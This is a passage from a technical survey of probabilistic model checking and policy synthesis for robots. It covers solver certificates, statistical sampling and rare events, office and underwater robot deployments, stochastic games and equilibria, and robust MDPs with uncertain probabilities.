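A lower bound needs more evidence, because if the robot can wait at s0, a false value of 1 there also satisfies the equations. The certificate must also give each state's distance from the goal, using only actions that support the claimed values. Waiting brings the robot no closer to the goal, so the claim of 1 fails. A claim of 0.96 at both s0 and s1 passes. The long route leads from s0 to s1, and continuing from s1 yields 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.96 = 0.9608, which is above the claimed 0.96. The distances are 2 for s0 and 1 for s1. Together with the upper bound, this proves that the best probability lies between 0.96 and 0.97.

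Chatterjee and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that valid certificates imply correct bounds, and generated a verified checker from the proof. They also extended Storm to produce certificates and used it to certify the reference results in a standard benchmark set. With a certificate, users don't have to trust the solver, but they still need an accurate model. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, had already developed certificates for queries that combine several requirements.

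### Sampling runs instead of solving the model

Statistical model checking simulates many runs of the model instead of solving the equations. It counts how many runs meet the requirement and reports the proportion with a statistical margin of error. It does not store the whole state space, so it can handle models that are too large to solve. Kwiatkowska and colleagues trace much of its development to biology, where researchers model large numbers of reacting molecules. They find that it works best for Markov chains and for requirements with a deadline. Without a deadline, it may be unclear when to end a run, as with the robot in the mud, which stays there for a million seconds on average.

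Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes ln(40)/0.0002 runs, which rounds up to 18,445. The number is the same for a model with four states as for one with 10^12. But making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.84 million for an error of 0.001.

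Rare events are a serious problem for sampling, because an error of 0.001 is useless when the risk should be one in a billion. Suppose N runs contain no failures. If the true risk were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls to 0.05 when p is about 3/N. So 3/N is the upper bound at 95% confidence, and showing that a risk is below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure, or 35 days at a thousand runs per second. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, and the test needs about 4.7 billion runs in total.

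Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating a version of the model in which failures are common, then correcting for the change. Suppose a crash requires two independent faults with probabilities 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, so its probability is 10⁻⁹. The engineer raises both to 0.1, and one run in a hundred now crashes on average. Each crash is given a weight of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, because the first fault is now a thousand times too likely and the second ten thousand times. The expected estimate is 0.01 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹, the correct probability. Ten thousand runs contain about a hundred crashes, whereas the same number of runs of the original model would almost certainly contain none. However, the engineer has to know which probabilities to raise. If crashes can also happen in a way that the engineer hasn't thought of, the simulation may never produce one, and the estimate will look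 precise but be too low. A model checker that can solve the whole model doesn't have this problem, provided that its numerical error is well below 10⁻⁹.

Choices in the model make sampling harder because a simulator has to pick an action, and the model gives no probabilities for that. If the simulator tosses a coin each time the delivery robot is at s0, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.7/0.76 ≈ 0.921. This value applies only to a robot that chooses by coin toss, and it lies between the worst case of 0.9 and the best case of 0.9615.

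Sampling many policies and keeping the one with the highest score doesn't fully solve this. The best policy may not be in the sample, and the highest score may be due to luck. With 1,000 policies and 95% confidence for each estimate, an average of up to 50 estimates could be off by more than the stated error. To have 95% confidence in all of them at once, δ, the allowed probability of such an error in each estimate, has to shrink to 0.05/1,000. Each policy then needs 52,984 runs for an error of 0.01, or about 53 million runs in total.

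### Automating the modelling step

Even with better solvers, engineers must still write the model and the formulas. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, for robot software designed as diagrams in the RoboChart language. A program translates the diagram into a PRISM model. The engineer enters each requirement in a fixed English template, and another program turns it into a formula. After PRISM checks the formula, the system adds the result to the robot's assurance case, a structured argument that the robot is safe.

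One example is a robot that carries mail between eight offices. It starts with 20 units of battery charge and uses one per move. The diagram has 8 states and 11 transitions, but the PRISM model has 643,972 states because it also tracks details such as the robot's position and remaining charge. Each check took 40 to 44 seconds, while generating the formulas and the evidence took about a tenth of a second.

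One requirement was that, for each office, the probability of the robot running out of power there is below 0.5. PRISM confirmed this for all eight offices. But a robot that always ran out of power would also meet the requirement, as long as no single office accounted for half or more of the failures. Automation didn't prevent this weakness, because engineers still choose the requirement and fit it into a template by hand. The templates also don't cover nested probability bounds, and when a check fails, the engineer has to find the cause with other tools.

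Language models can write the policy instead. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), Arya, Mora and colleagues had them write short lists of rules for robots in grid worlds. The robot has to visit three goals in order and avoid a moving obstacle, and each move slips sideways with probability 0.3. A typical rule allows any move that brings the robot closer to the next goal and can't slip into the obstacle's path. PRISM computes a lower and an upper bound for each requirement by interval iteration, and the system accepts the rules only if the less favourable bound meets the requirement. Otherwise, the language model gets a report of where the rules failed and tries again. In one case, the probability of avoiding the obstacle was 0.187, below the required 0.7. The report showed that a rule allowed a move that could slip into the obstacle,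 and the language model added a condition to exclude such moves.

The rules also worked on maps the language model hadn't seen. Those written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91% of new random maps, compared with 77% for policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). Repeated attempts without the reports also reached only 77%. In long games of Pac-Man, none of the rule lists passed, though the limit on the risk of being caught was only 0.009 above the lowest risk any policy could achieve.

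Checking an existing rule list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while computing a new policy for a grid world took 15 to 103 times as long. Rules can also make a model small enough to check, because they exclude many actions and the states those actions lead to. For the longest Pac-Man game, PRISM couldn't build the full model, but it could check the 14.1 million states that remained under the rules.

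These guarantees don't depend on trusting the language model, because PRISM rejects rules that don't meet the requirements. People wrote the models of the grid worlds and games, along with the vocabulary for the rules. The models had no similar check, and Arya and colleagues assume that the probabilities in them are exact.

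## Building policies for robots (from 2009)

Engineers first used model checkers on finished designs, such as the Bluetooth protocol, and changed the designs by hand if the results were poor. Around 2009, roboticists began to use the same calculation to construct policies. They describe the building and the mission, and a program returns a policy and the probability that it succeeds. Kwiatkowska and colleagues see a clear trend in recent years towards such "correct-by-construction" policies, although these policies are correct only for the model.

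Roboticists were already writing missions in temporal logic, but their models either gave each action a single outcome or listed several outcomes without probabilities. *A Probabilistic Approach for Control of a Stochastic System from LTL Specifications* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2009) divided the possible states of a noisy system into regions and treated a fixed set of controllers as actions to produce an MDP. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) added uncertainty about the surroundings. The robot is given the probability that a property holds in each region, such as there being a parcel to collect, but can observe whether it holds only when it gets there.

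### From a floor plan to a policy

Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2012), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, applied the approach to a small wheeled robot in a test site with nine corridors, five intersections and movable foam walls. The robot moved between regions using basic manoeuvres, which could take it into the wrong region. They used physical experiments, simulations and statistical tests to estimate how often this happened. Each state of their MDP records a sequence of regions, because the current region alone may not determine the probabilities of the next move.

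They labelled regions as safe, relatively safe or unsafe, and marked where there were medical supplies. In one mission, the robot had to reach a destination by travelling only through safe regions or through relatively safe regions where a certain medical supply was available. Another mission had a nested probability bound, which required the robot to avoid every region from which it would end up in a relatively safe region with probability 0.5 or more. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest probability of success, which is limited by how reliably the robot carries out manoeuvres such as turns.

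The method also requires the robot to know exactly which region it is in. To make this assumption realistic, Lahijanian and colleagues put radio-frequency tags in the building at the boundaries between regions, and the robot read them as it passed.

*Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) describes a complete pipeline for offices. An engineer marks useful places on a floor plan, such as desks and both sides of each door, and connects them to form a network. Data from earlier trips provide each connection's outcome probabilities and average duration, which depend on the time of day. In the paper's example, a move from place v3 to place v4 at 9 am succeeds with probability 0.7, ends at another place, v0, with probability 0.2, and leaves the robot stuck with probability 0.1. At lunchtime, when the area is crowded,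 the probability of getting stuck rises to 0.4 and the average duration rises from 8.5 to 12 seconds.

The robot doesn't know whether a door is open until it checks, so the model has a variable for each door that can be unknown, open or closed. Six doors can multiply the number of states by up to 3^6 = 729, so the model grows exponentially with the number of rooms. The basic version assumes that a door stays as the robot found it. Because people close doors, in a variant the robot has to check an open door again once it has moved on.

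The engineer writes the mission in co-safe LTL, the part of LTL for tasks that can be completed in finite time. "Visit three rooms" is co-safe, but "never enter the hazard" is not, because the robot could still enter it later. PRISM combines the model with the automaton for the mission and solves the product. Another program translates the resulting policy into commands for the robot's navigation software.

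Lacerda and colleagues tested this on a simulated office with six rooms. The robot had to visit three of them and stay out of v0, where it might block a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9. Every move was certain to succeed except the direct one from v3 to v4, which ended in v0 with probability 0.2. The policy takes a detour to avoid that move and succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, which is the probability that all three doors are open. Using the direct move once would lower this to 0.8 × 0.729 = 0.583.

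In the other 27% of runs, the robot finds a closed door. The full mission is then impossible, so every action has a success probability of 0, and a robot that only maximises this probability stops. But its users would still want it to check the other rooms. Lacerda and colleagues therefore gave the policy three aims in order of priority: maximise the probability of success, then complete as much of the mission as possible, then minimise the expected time. They measure progress by how close the automaton is to its final state. Value iteration keeps a separate value for each aim and uses the lower-priority ones only to break ties. With this policy, a robot that finds a closed door goes on to the nearest unvisited room. A run takes 17.27 seconds on average, or 18.27 if it succeeds and 14.58 if it fails, since a robot that can't enter a room has less to do.

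In the largest real building, an innovation centre in Milton Keynes, the map had 94 places and four doors that someone had to hold open. The robot had to collect an object from one person and deliver it to another, or bring it back if the receiver didn't take it. It then had to drive to one of several waiting places so that it wouldn't stand awkwardly next to someone. The model had 10,976 states and the product had 16,672. Building the model, solving it and preparing the policy took less than seven seconds, so the robot could plan each task just before starting it.

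A run also satisfies the formula for this mission if the sender never hands over an object, or if the robot returns the object to the sender. This is reasonable, since the robot can't make people take part. But a success probability of 0.99 wouldn't mean that 99% of objects reach the receiver. To find that number, one would have to compute the probability of delivery separately.

### Trading success against time

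Putting success first means that even a tiny increase in its probability outweighs any delay. An engineer may want a different balance, and multi-objective synthesis computes which combinations of success probability, time, battery use and other quantities are possible.

The delivery robot from the earlier sections can always take the short route or always take the long one. It can also switch from the long route to the short one after a certain number of attempts:

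| Policy | Probability of reaching the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0.900 | 1.00 |
| Long once, then short | 0.932 | 2.48 |
| Long up to twice, then short | 0.947 | 3.19 |
| Long up to three times, then short | 0.955 | 3.53 |
| Always long | 0.962 | 3.85 |

Each policy takes more time to gain some reliability. On a graph, the five points lie on a straight line, and no policy can do better. This line is the Pareto curve of the problem, the set of results where one objective can improve only if another gets worse. If the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.95, the fastest policy in the table takes 3.53 steps on average.

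A random choice can do slightly better. Before each delivery, the robot chooses "always long" with probability 0.8125 and "always short" otherwise. It then succeeds with probability exactly 0.95 and takes 3.31 steps on average. Randomising never helps with a single objective, but here it lets the robot achieve the trade-offs on the line between the policies in the table. The guarantee of 0.95 is an average over both kinds of delivery. The 19% of deliveries that use the short route still have a risk of 0.1, which may be unacceptable if the hazard could injure someone.

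An average also doesn't show how likely the robot is to meet a deadline. "Always long" takes 3.85 steps on average, but its probability of reaching the goal within four steps is only 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.74. *Multi-objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2017) computes policies that guarantee a probability of finishing the task by a given time, while also pursuing less important goals.

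With more objectives, the curve becomes a surface. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show one for a mobile robot that can determine its position in several ways. Each point on the surface is a different trade-off between avoiding collisions, reaching the target and saving energy. People have to choose a point after the tool computes the surface.

### Robots in offices and a care home

The longest test of these methods on real robots was STRANDS, a European research project. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports on the project's first four deployments. In a security company's office in Tewkesbury, England, a robot checked fire exits and looked for unusual events. In a care home for elderly people in Vienna, a robot guided visitors, gave residents information and helped with walking therapy.

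| Deployment | Distance | Tasks completed | Total running time | Longest run | Share of permitted time spent on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, 2014 | 27.9 km | 1,985 | 21 days | 7 days | 39% |
| Office, 2014 | 20.6 km | 963 | 21 days | 7 days | 18% |
| Care home, 2015 | 23.4 km | 865 | 27 days | 15 days | 54% |
| Office, 2015 | 44.3 km | 4,631 | 35 days | 28 days | 51% |

The robots ran for a total of 104 days, or about 2,500 hours, including charging time. A run ended when a robot had a failure it couldn't recover from or needed an expert's help.

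Each time a robot moved between two places on its map, it recorded whether it had succeeded and how long it took. A separate program looked for regular patterns in these records, such as a corridor that is busy every day at noon, and predicted the probabilities for the time of the next task. The robot then solved an MDP with these predictions. The resulting policy avoids places where the robot has had trouble before, if there is a good alternative. But the MDP treats the estimates as exact, even for a connection that the robot has used only a few times.

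Navigation still failed often. In the 2015 deployments, the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation failures, for example by reversing or asking a person for a push. Only 900 attempts succeeded, where success meant no new failure within a minute or a metre. Robots stuck on carpet tried driving their motors faster, which worked 16 times out of 263. But a robot could try again after an unsuccessful attempt, and one successful recovery could save a run that had lasted weeks.

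The runs mostly ended for reasons outside the MDP. Two of the seven runs in 2015 ended because of bugs in the project's software, and four because of faults in other software or hardware. One of those four was the 28-day run, which stopped when the motors no longer responded to commands. The remaining run ended when a decorator switched the robot off. A guarantee about navigation covers closed doors and crowded corridors, but doesn't show how long the robot will keep working.

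Lacerda and colleagues report that robots used their planning model for more than eight months in total during the project's later years. Neither they nor Hawes and colleagues compare the predicted success probabilities with how often the robots succeeded, so the deployments show that the planner was practical to use, but not whether tasks with a predicted probability of 0.9 succeeded about nine times out of ten. The robot completed 4,631 tasks in the office in 2015, which would have been enough data to check. If those tasks were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of only 0.02 for the average success rate at 95% confidence.

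### Collecting data in Loch Ness

Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks*, used synthesis for an autonomous underwater vehicle. Sensors on the seabed can record data for months, but sending the data to land is hard because affordable acoustic modems have a range of about 2 km and transmit only hundreds of bits per second. A research ship has to visit one large network in the North Atlantic every 18 months to collect its data. A small underwater vehicle could do such work at a lower cost, but it has no satellite positioning below the surface. After it travels 1 km without outside signals, its position estimate may be off by 100 to 300 metres.

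Budd and colleagues defined each underwater location by the sensors that the vehicle can communicate with there, because including every possible position in the model would require many states and a way to handle a position the vehicle can't observe. The vehicle sends out a signal, and the sensors that respond determine its location. The rest of the state records the elapsed time and how much data each sensor has left. Before the mission, only the probabilities of different amounts of data are known. When a sensor reports what it holds, the policy can use the actual amount.

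Many simulator runs provided estimates of where the vehicle ends up after each move and how long the move takes. PRISM then computed a policy that maximises the expected value of the data collected in 75 minutes. The vehicle stored the policy as a table of about 1 GB, so its small computer only had to look up the next action.

The trial in Loch Ness had five sensors. They held routine measurements, worth 1 point per byte, and records of rare events, worth 5. A hand-designed plan, used for comparison, visited all the sensors by the shortest route and aimed to spend equal time at each. On one run each, with the same data in the sensors, the policy scored 8,860 and the hand-designed plan 5,256. The policy skipped the most distant sensor and used the time to collect more data from the others.

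With only one run of each, the result could have been luck, so Budd and colleagues repeated the scenario 20 times in simulation. The policy averaged 7,939 points and the hand-designed plan 5,527. The policy's advantage grew when the vehicle received position signals less often. The score in the loch is close to what the simulator gives, but this doesn't test the simulator's predictions, because they had adjusted it to match conditions in the trial and report no prediction from beforehand. The policy also has no safety guarantee, since it maximises an average score rather than the probability of meeting a requirement.

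### When someone else makes some of the choices

In all these models, people and other machines appear only as chance events. This works for a door that is open 90% of the time, but less well for someone who reacts to the robot or has goals of their own. Stochastic games include such agents as players. Like an MDP, a stochastic game has states, actions and probabilities, but two or more players choose the actions.

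In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there. Suppose a forklift driver works in the delivery robot's side corridor. If the driver gives way, the probabilities there are the same as before. If the driver keeps going, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.3, returns to the junction with probability 0.6 and enters the hazard with probability 0.1. To find what the robot can guarantee, the equations take the maximum where the robot chooses and the minimum where the driver does:

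x₀ = max(0.9, x₁)

x₁ = min(0.5 + 0.48x₀, 0.3 + 0.6x₀)

The solution is x₀ = 0.9 and x₁ = 0.84, so the robot should take the short route. The result of each combination shows why:

| Robot's policy | Driver always gives way | Driver always keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Always long | 0.962 | 0.750 |

The short route guarantees 0.9 whatever the driver does. The long route is better with a considerate driver and much worse with an inconsiderate one. If the engineer knows how often the driver gives way, the problem becomes an MDP again. "Always long" is then the better policy if the driver gives way more than about 65% of the time. Modeling the problem as a game requires no such estimate, but it means planning for the worst possible driver behavior, even though the driver probably doesn't want to harm the robot.

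The logic rPATL (reward probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic) expresses requirements of this kind. It puts a group of players in front of a formula, as in

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [ F goal ]

which means that the robot has a policy that reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95, whatever the other players do. This is false here, because the robot can guarantee only 0.9. The formula ⟨⟨robot, driver⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [ F goal ] is true, because the two can achieve 0.962 if they work together. Parker describes the logic as a mixture of control and verification: the model checker looks for the best policy for the players in the group and checks it against every policy of the others. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, does these calculations.

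One application is a drone that a human operator partly controls. In a small example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the operator decides whether a robot goes east or west, and the robot then chooses its speed. One query is whether the operator can, with probability at least 0.6, get the robot to its target without a crash, whatever the robot does. Another is how much battery charge the robot can ensure it has after ten steps, whatever the operator decides.

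They also describe a larger model of a surveillance drone that has to stay out of restricted areas. The balance between mission time and the risk of entering a restricted area changes with the operator's accuracy. Treating the operator purely as an opponent would make little sense, because the worst possible operator would steer the drone straight into a restricted area. But including the operator's accuracy in the model makes the guarantee depend on measuring it correctly, for example when the operator is tired.

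### Choosing at the same time

In a turn-based game, each player sees what the others have done before choosing, but robots that move at the same time don't have this information. Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors while an opponent blocks one of them. The robot never gets through if the opponent sees its choice first, and always gets through if it sees the blocked door first. If both choose at the same time, no fixed choice guarantees the robot anything, but picking a door at random gets it through with probability 1/2, whatever the opponent does.

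In concurrent stochastic games, players choose simultaneously, and the best policies often have to be random. Parker gives an example with two investors and a market that can bar them from investing. A turn-based model gives results that are too pessimistic because the market can respond to the investors' decisions, an unrealistic advantage that the concurrent model removes.

These games take more work to solve because each round of value iteration involves solving a small game for every state, using linear programming. Parker reports that PRISM-games can solve concurrent games with about three million states. That is large for a game, but a team of just four robots with 100 possible positions each has 100 million joint states.

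### Guarantees that depend on an equilibrium

The example of two robots at opposite ends of a three-cell corridor shows how much each robot's success depends on the other. Each robot's goal is to reach the opposite end. In the version Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, robots that try to enter the same cell crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise stay where they are. To keep the model simple, robots in neighbouring cells can swap places safely.

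If the robots cooperate, both can succeed with probability 1. Robot 1 moves to the middle while robot 2 waits, then they swap places, and robot 2 moves on to its goal. But if robot 2 stays in its starting cell, which is robot 1's goal, robot 1 can never get there without a crash. The probability of success that robot 1 can guarantee on its own, whatever robot 2 does, is therefore 0.

Neither number describes two delivery robots in the same building well, because their goals differ but neither robot's goal is to make the other fail. PRISM-games can instead compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. There may be several equilibria, so the tool looks for one with the highest total, such as the sum of the two robots' probabilities of success. In the corridor, the plan in which robot 1 goes first is such an equilibrium, because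 both robots succeed with probability 1 and neither can do better.

Parker reports on two robots that start in opposite corners of a 10 × 10 grid and must each reach the diagonally opposite corner before a deadline. On average, they succeed more often with equilibrium policies than with policies computed one after the other. PRISM-games has computed equilibria for models with about two million states.

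An equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee than one that holds against any behaviour, because it requires every player to follow its part of the plan. A player may not do so if its goals differ from those in the model or if it has a fault. The definition ensures only that a player who departs from the plan gains nothing. The other players may lose a great deal, as robot 1 does if robot 2 never moves.

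The players also have to follow the same equilibrium. The corridor has a second equilibrium, in which robot 2 goes first. If each robot follows the plan in which it goes first, both head for the middle and crash with probability 0.1, so they will eventually crash if they keep trying. If each follows the plan in which the other goes first, both wait forever. Two companies could get one of these outcomes even if each installed a policy that is part of a good equilibrium.

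A shared signal can solve this problem. In a correlated equilibrium, all players receive a random signal, like a traffic light, and it is in each player's interest to follow it if the others do. Parker reports that these equilibria are also 4 to 20 times faster to compute. The equilibrium with the highest total payoff may be unequal, so the tool can instead look for the one with the smallest difference between the players' payoffs. But the robots now depend on everyone receiving the signal.

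Designers can also check in advance whether players would have a reason to break the rules. Parker describes a study of a protocol for small electricity networks, in which households delay some of their use by random amounts to avoid peaks in demand. The study modelled groups of households that ignore the protocol, in games with up to about six million states. The study found that a single household could benefit from ignoring the protocol, so it would have been unsafe to rely on a guarantee that assumed everyone would follow it. Adding penalties to the protocol reversed the incentive.

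## Probabilities known only within bounds (from 2012)

The STRANDS robots planned as if their estimated probabilities were exact. But a small error in an estimate can change which policy is best, as it did for the delivery robot when the risk in the side corridor was 0.06 instead of 0.02. Let h be that risk, and suppose the robot still reaches the goal from the corridor with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to the junction. "Always long" then succeeds with probability 0.5/(0.5 + h), which equals the short route's 0.9 at h = 0.0556. The short route is better if h is any higher. To choose a route, the engineer has to know whether the corridor's risk is nearer 2% or 6%, and a hundred trips may not be enough to tell.

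Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, raised this objection to MDPs in general. They proposed replacing each list of probabilities with a set of possible lists and computing the policy with the best worst case over that set. They found that this takes practically no more computing time than solving an ordinary MDP. Their journal article *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) and Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002, journal version 2005) became the standard references for what are now called robust MDPs.

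*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), traces the idea back to interval Markov chains in formal verification and "bounded-parameter" MDPs in AI. Early work in operations research mostly optimised rewards, either over a fixed number of steps or with later rewards discounted. Wolff, Topcu and Murray extended the method to requirements in linear temporal logic in *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2011; published as a conference paper in 2012). They take the product of the uncertain model and an automaton for the requirement, as in an ordinary MDP, and then compute the policy with the highest worst-case probability of satisfying the requirement.

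### The robust equation

In a robust MDP, the policy picks an action and an imagined opponent, which the literature calls nature, then picks the worst probabilities in the permitted set. The value of a state is therefore:

x(s) = maxₐ min Σ P(s′) · x(s′)

The minimum is over all the distributions P that the model permits for action a in state s. For the probability of entering a hazard, max and min swap. The equation resembles the one for the robot and the forklift driver, with nature in the driver's place. Nature usually has infinitely many options, whereas the driver had two, so each round of value iteration needs a way to find the worst distribution.

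In an interval MDP, where each probability has a lower and an upper bound, sorting is enough. Suppose the engineer knows only the following bounds for the side corridor, and the current value of s0 is 0.9:

| Next state | Value | Lower bound | Upper bound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hazard | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| s0 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| goal | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The algorithm sorts the next states from worst to best and gives each its lower bound. The lower bounds add up to 0.89, which leaves 0.11 to distribute. Raising the hazard, the worst state, to its upper bound uses 0.03. The remaining 0.08 goes to s0, and the goal stays at its lower bound. Raising s0 to its upper bound as well would make the three probabilities add up to 1.02. The new value of s1 is 0.45 + 0.51 × 0.9 = 0.909. Repeating the calculation leads to 0.45/0.49 ≈ 0.918 at both s0 and s1, so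 "always long" is still the better policy and guarantees 0.918.

The equation allows the risk to take a new value within its bounds each time the robot enters the corridor, although the engineer may believe that the risk is fixed but unknown. Suilen and colleagues report that Iyengar proved the worst-case value is the same either way when the bounds for each state and action are independent, because under a memoryless policy the worst-case probabilities are the same on every visit. The guarantee therefore also covers a risk that changes between visits, for example because the corridor is busier at noon, as long as it stays within the bounds.

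### Independent bounds and shared causes

This method relies on rectangularity, which means that nature's choice for one action in one state doesn't restrict its choices for any other state-action pair. The search for the worst case then splits into a small separate problem for each pair. Iyengar proved that, under this condition, the main results for ordinary MDPs carry over to robust ones.

Real uncertainties often have a shared cause. Parker gives the examples of an underwater vehicle in unknown currents and a scheduler that uses the same faulty processor for many tasks. Suppose the vehicle travels to a sensor and back in a steady current, and each leg succeeds with probability 0.99 with the current and 0.9 against it. The vehicle travels with the current on exactly one leg, whichever way the water flows, so the trip succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. An interval MDP lets each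 leg's probability vary independently between 0.9 and 0.99, so its worst case is 0.9 on both legs, which would require the current to reverse halfway. The guarantee drops to 0.81. It is still valid because the independent bounds include both real cases, but an engineer using this bound who needs 0.85 would reject a vehicle that meets the requirement.

Keeping the dependencies makes the problem much harder. According to Suilen and colleagues' summary, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) shows that for discounted rewards and a fixed but unknown model, even computing the worst-case value of a given policy is NP-hard if dependencies can link any states, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The best policy may also need memory. For example, a vehicle slowed by the current on the way out can use this to predict that the current will help it on the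 way back, and so decide whether to visit another sensor first.

In a middle case, dependencies link the actions within a state but not different states. If the set of possible probabilities is also convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, evaluating a policy takes only polynomial time. However, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, one unknown number between 0.1 and 0.9 affects two actions in opposite ways, so a value that is bad for one is good for the other. If the number can depend on the action chosen, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of only 55. If the number must be set before the agent acts, the agent can guarantee 75 by tossing a coin between the two actions. The right model depends on the application, and Suilen and colleagues note that papers often don't state which one they assume.

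### Keeping the unknown as a symbol

Parametric model checking handles shared causes by leaving the unknown in the model as a symbol that can appear in many transitions. For "always long", the model checker returns the formula 0.5/(0.5 + h), which the engineer can solve for h. The policy meets the requirement of 0.95 if h is at most 0.0263. If the current risk is higher, it would have to be reduced to that value, for instance by adding a mirror at a blind corner.

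The two methods suit different problems. With a robust MDP, the engineer looks for one policy that works for every permitted value. Suilen and colleagues describe the usual parametric problem as the reverse, finding one value for which the requirement holds under every policy. This is useful when the engineer can set the value, as with the bias of a coin in a randomised protocol. The parametric problem is also hard to solve. With memoryless policies that don't randomise, it is NP-complete for a fixed number of parameters, and harder still if the number can grow.

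For some parameters, engineers have past data on how the values vary. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone whose transition probabilities depend on the weather. With historical weather records, an engineer can compute the probability that the drone flies safely on a random day instead of planning for the worst possible weather. That probability depends on whether the drone can choose its policy after seeing the day's weather or must use a single policy for all weather. Requiring a single policy is more demanding, but it is realistic if the drone can't measure the wind along its route.

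### Bounds from counts

The bounds have to come from somewhere, and the usual source is counting. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 trips into the side corridor and two end in the hazard. The standard exact 95% interval for a proportion gives an upper bound of 0.070 on h. At that risk, a result of two or fewer hazards would still occur 2.5% of the time, and at any higher risk it would be rarer. If the other figures are known, the guarantees are:

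| Trips | Hazards | Upper bound on h | "Always long" guarantees | "Always short" guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.070 | 0.877 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.031 | 0.942 | 0.900 |

After 100 trips the robust policy is "always short", with a guarantee of 0.9. After 1,000 trips it is "always long", with a guarantee of 0.942. The observed risk is 2% in both cases, and the result changes only because the extra trips rule out higher risks. An engineer who treated 2% as exact would have chosen the long route both times and reported 0.9615. Guaranteeing the original requirement of 0.95 would take about 2,500 trips with the same share of hazards.

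The robot's choice of route also depends on the statistical method. Hoeffding's inequality is simple but gives the same margin for rare events as for common ones. With it, the upper bound on h would be 0.156 after 100 trips and 0.063 after 1,000, so the robot would still take the short route. The robot would need about 1,460 trips to switch.

Most models have many estimated probabilities, so the engineer has to divide the total error rate of 0.05 among them, as when sampling many policies. The chance that at least one interval is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If the delivery robot's engineers also have to estimate the risk on the short route, each estimate gets 0.025. The upper bound on h then rises from 0.031 to 0.032, and the guarantee for "always long" falls from 0.942 to 0.939. Dividing the error rate widens each interval fairly little, even among many estimates.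 Gathering the data is a greater burden, because the robot has to try every action in every state often enough to count its outcomes.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* takes the same approach with a single region for all the unknown probabilities. It uses a record of past behaviour to derive a region that contains the true values with a chosen probability, then finds the policy with the best worst case in that region. Fu and Topcu, in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, let the system explore while it learns. Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for a temporal-logic requirement with probability 1 − δ, and the number of observations it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

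In the general form of a guarantee, M is now a set of models, and c is the confidence that the true one is among them. After the delivery robot has made 1,000 trips, we can say with confidence 0.95 that "always long" reaches the goal with probability at least 0.942. The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the robot made all its trips at night, we can't tell from the data how risky the corridor is at noon, and more night trips would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

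### An underwater robot that updates its own bounds

Counting past occurrences cannot give a useful estimate of the risk of an event that has never happened, such as a vehicle damaging itself, although this risk may be the most important number in the model. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) combine observations with prior beliefs and recompute the bounds during the mission. Their models use rates, such as failures per hour, instead of probabilities per step.

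For common events, the estimate is a weighted average of the rate experts expected and the rate observed so far. The experts' rate counts as if it came from a certain period of observation. Because experts disagree, Zhao and colleagues use ranges for both the expected rate and that period, which gives a range of estimates. Suppose experts expect 0.01 to 0.03 failures per minute, and their opinion counts as 10 to 20 minutes of observation. If the vehicle then fails three times in 30 minutes, the lowest estimate is (20 × 0.01 + 3)/50 = 0.064 failures per minute and the highest is (10 × 0.03 + 3)/40 = 0.0825.

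For an event that hasn't occurred, the method needs only a few statements of belief about its rate. In the case study, these were roughly that the rate of serious damage is below 10⁻⁸ with probability 0.88 and between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ with probability 0.1. Infinitely many probability distributions fit these statements. Zhao and colleagues proved formulas for the lowest and highest estimates these distributions can give after a certain time without damage. Safe operation lowers the highest estimate, but never below 10⁻⁸, because one of the distributions rules out every smaller rate. A long safe record therefore can't fully replace more precise initial beliefs.

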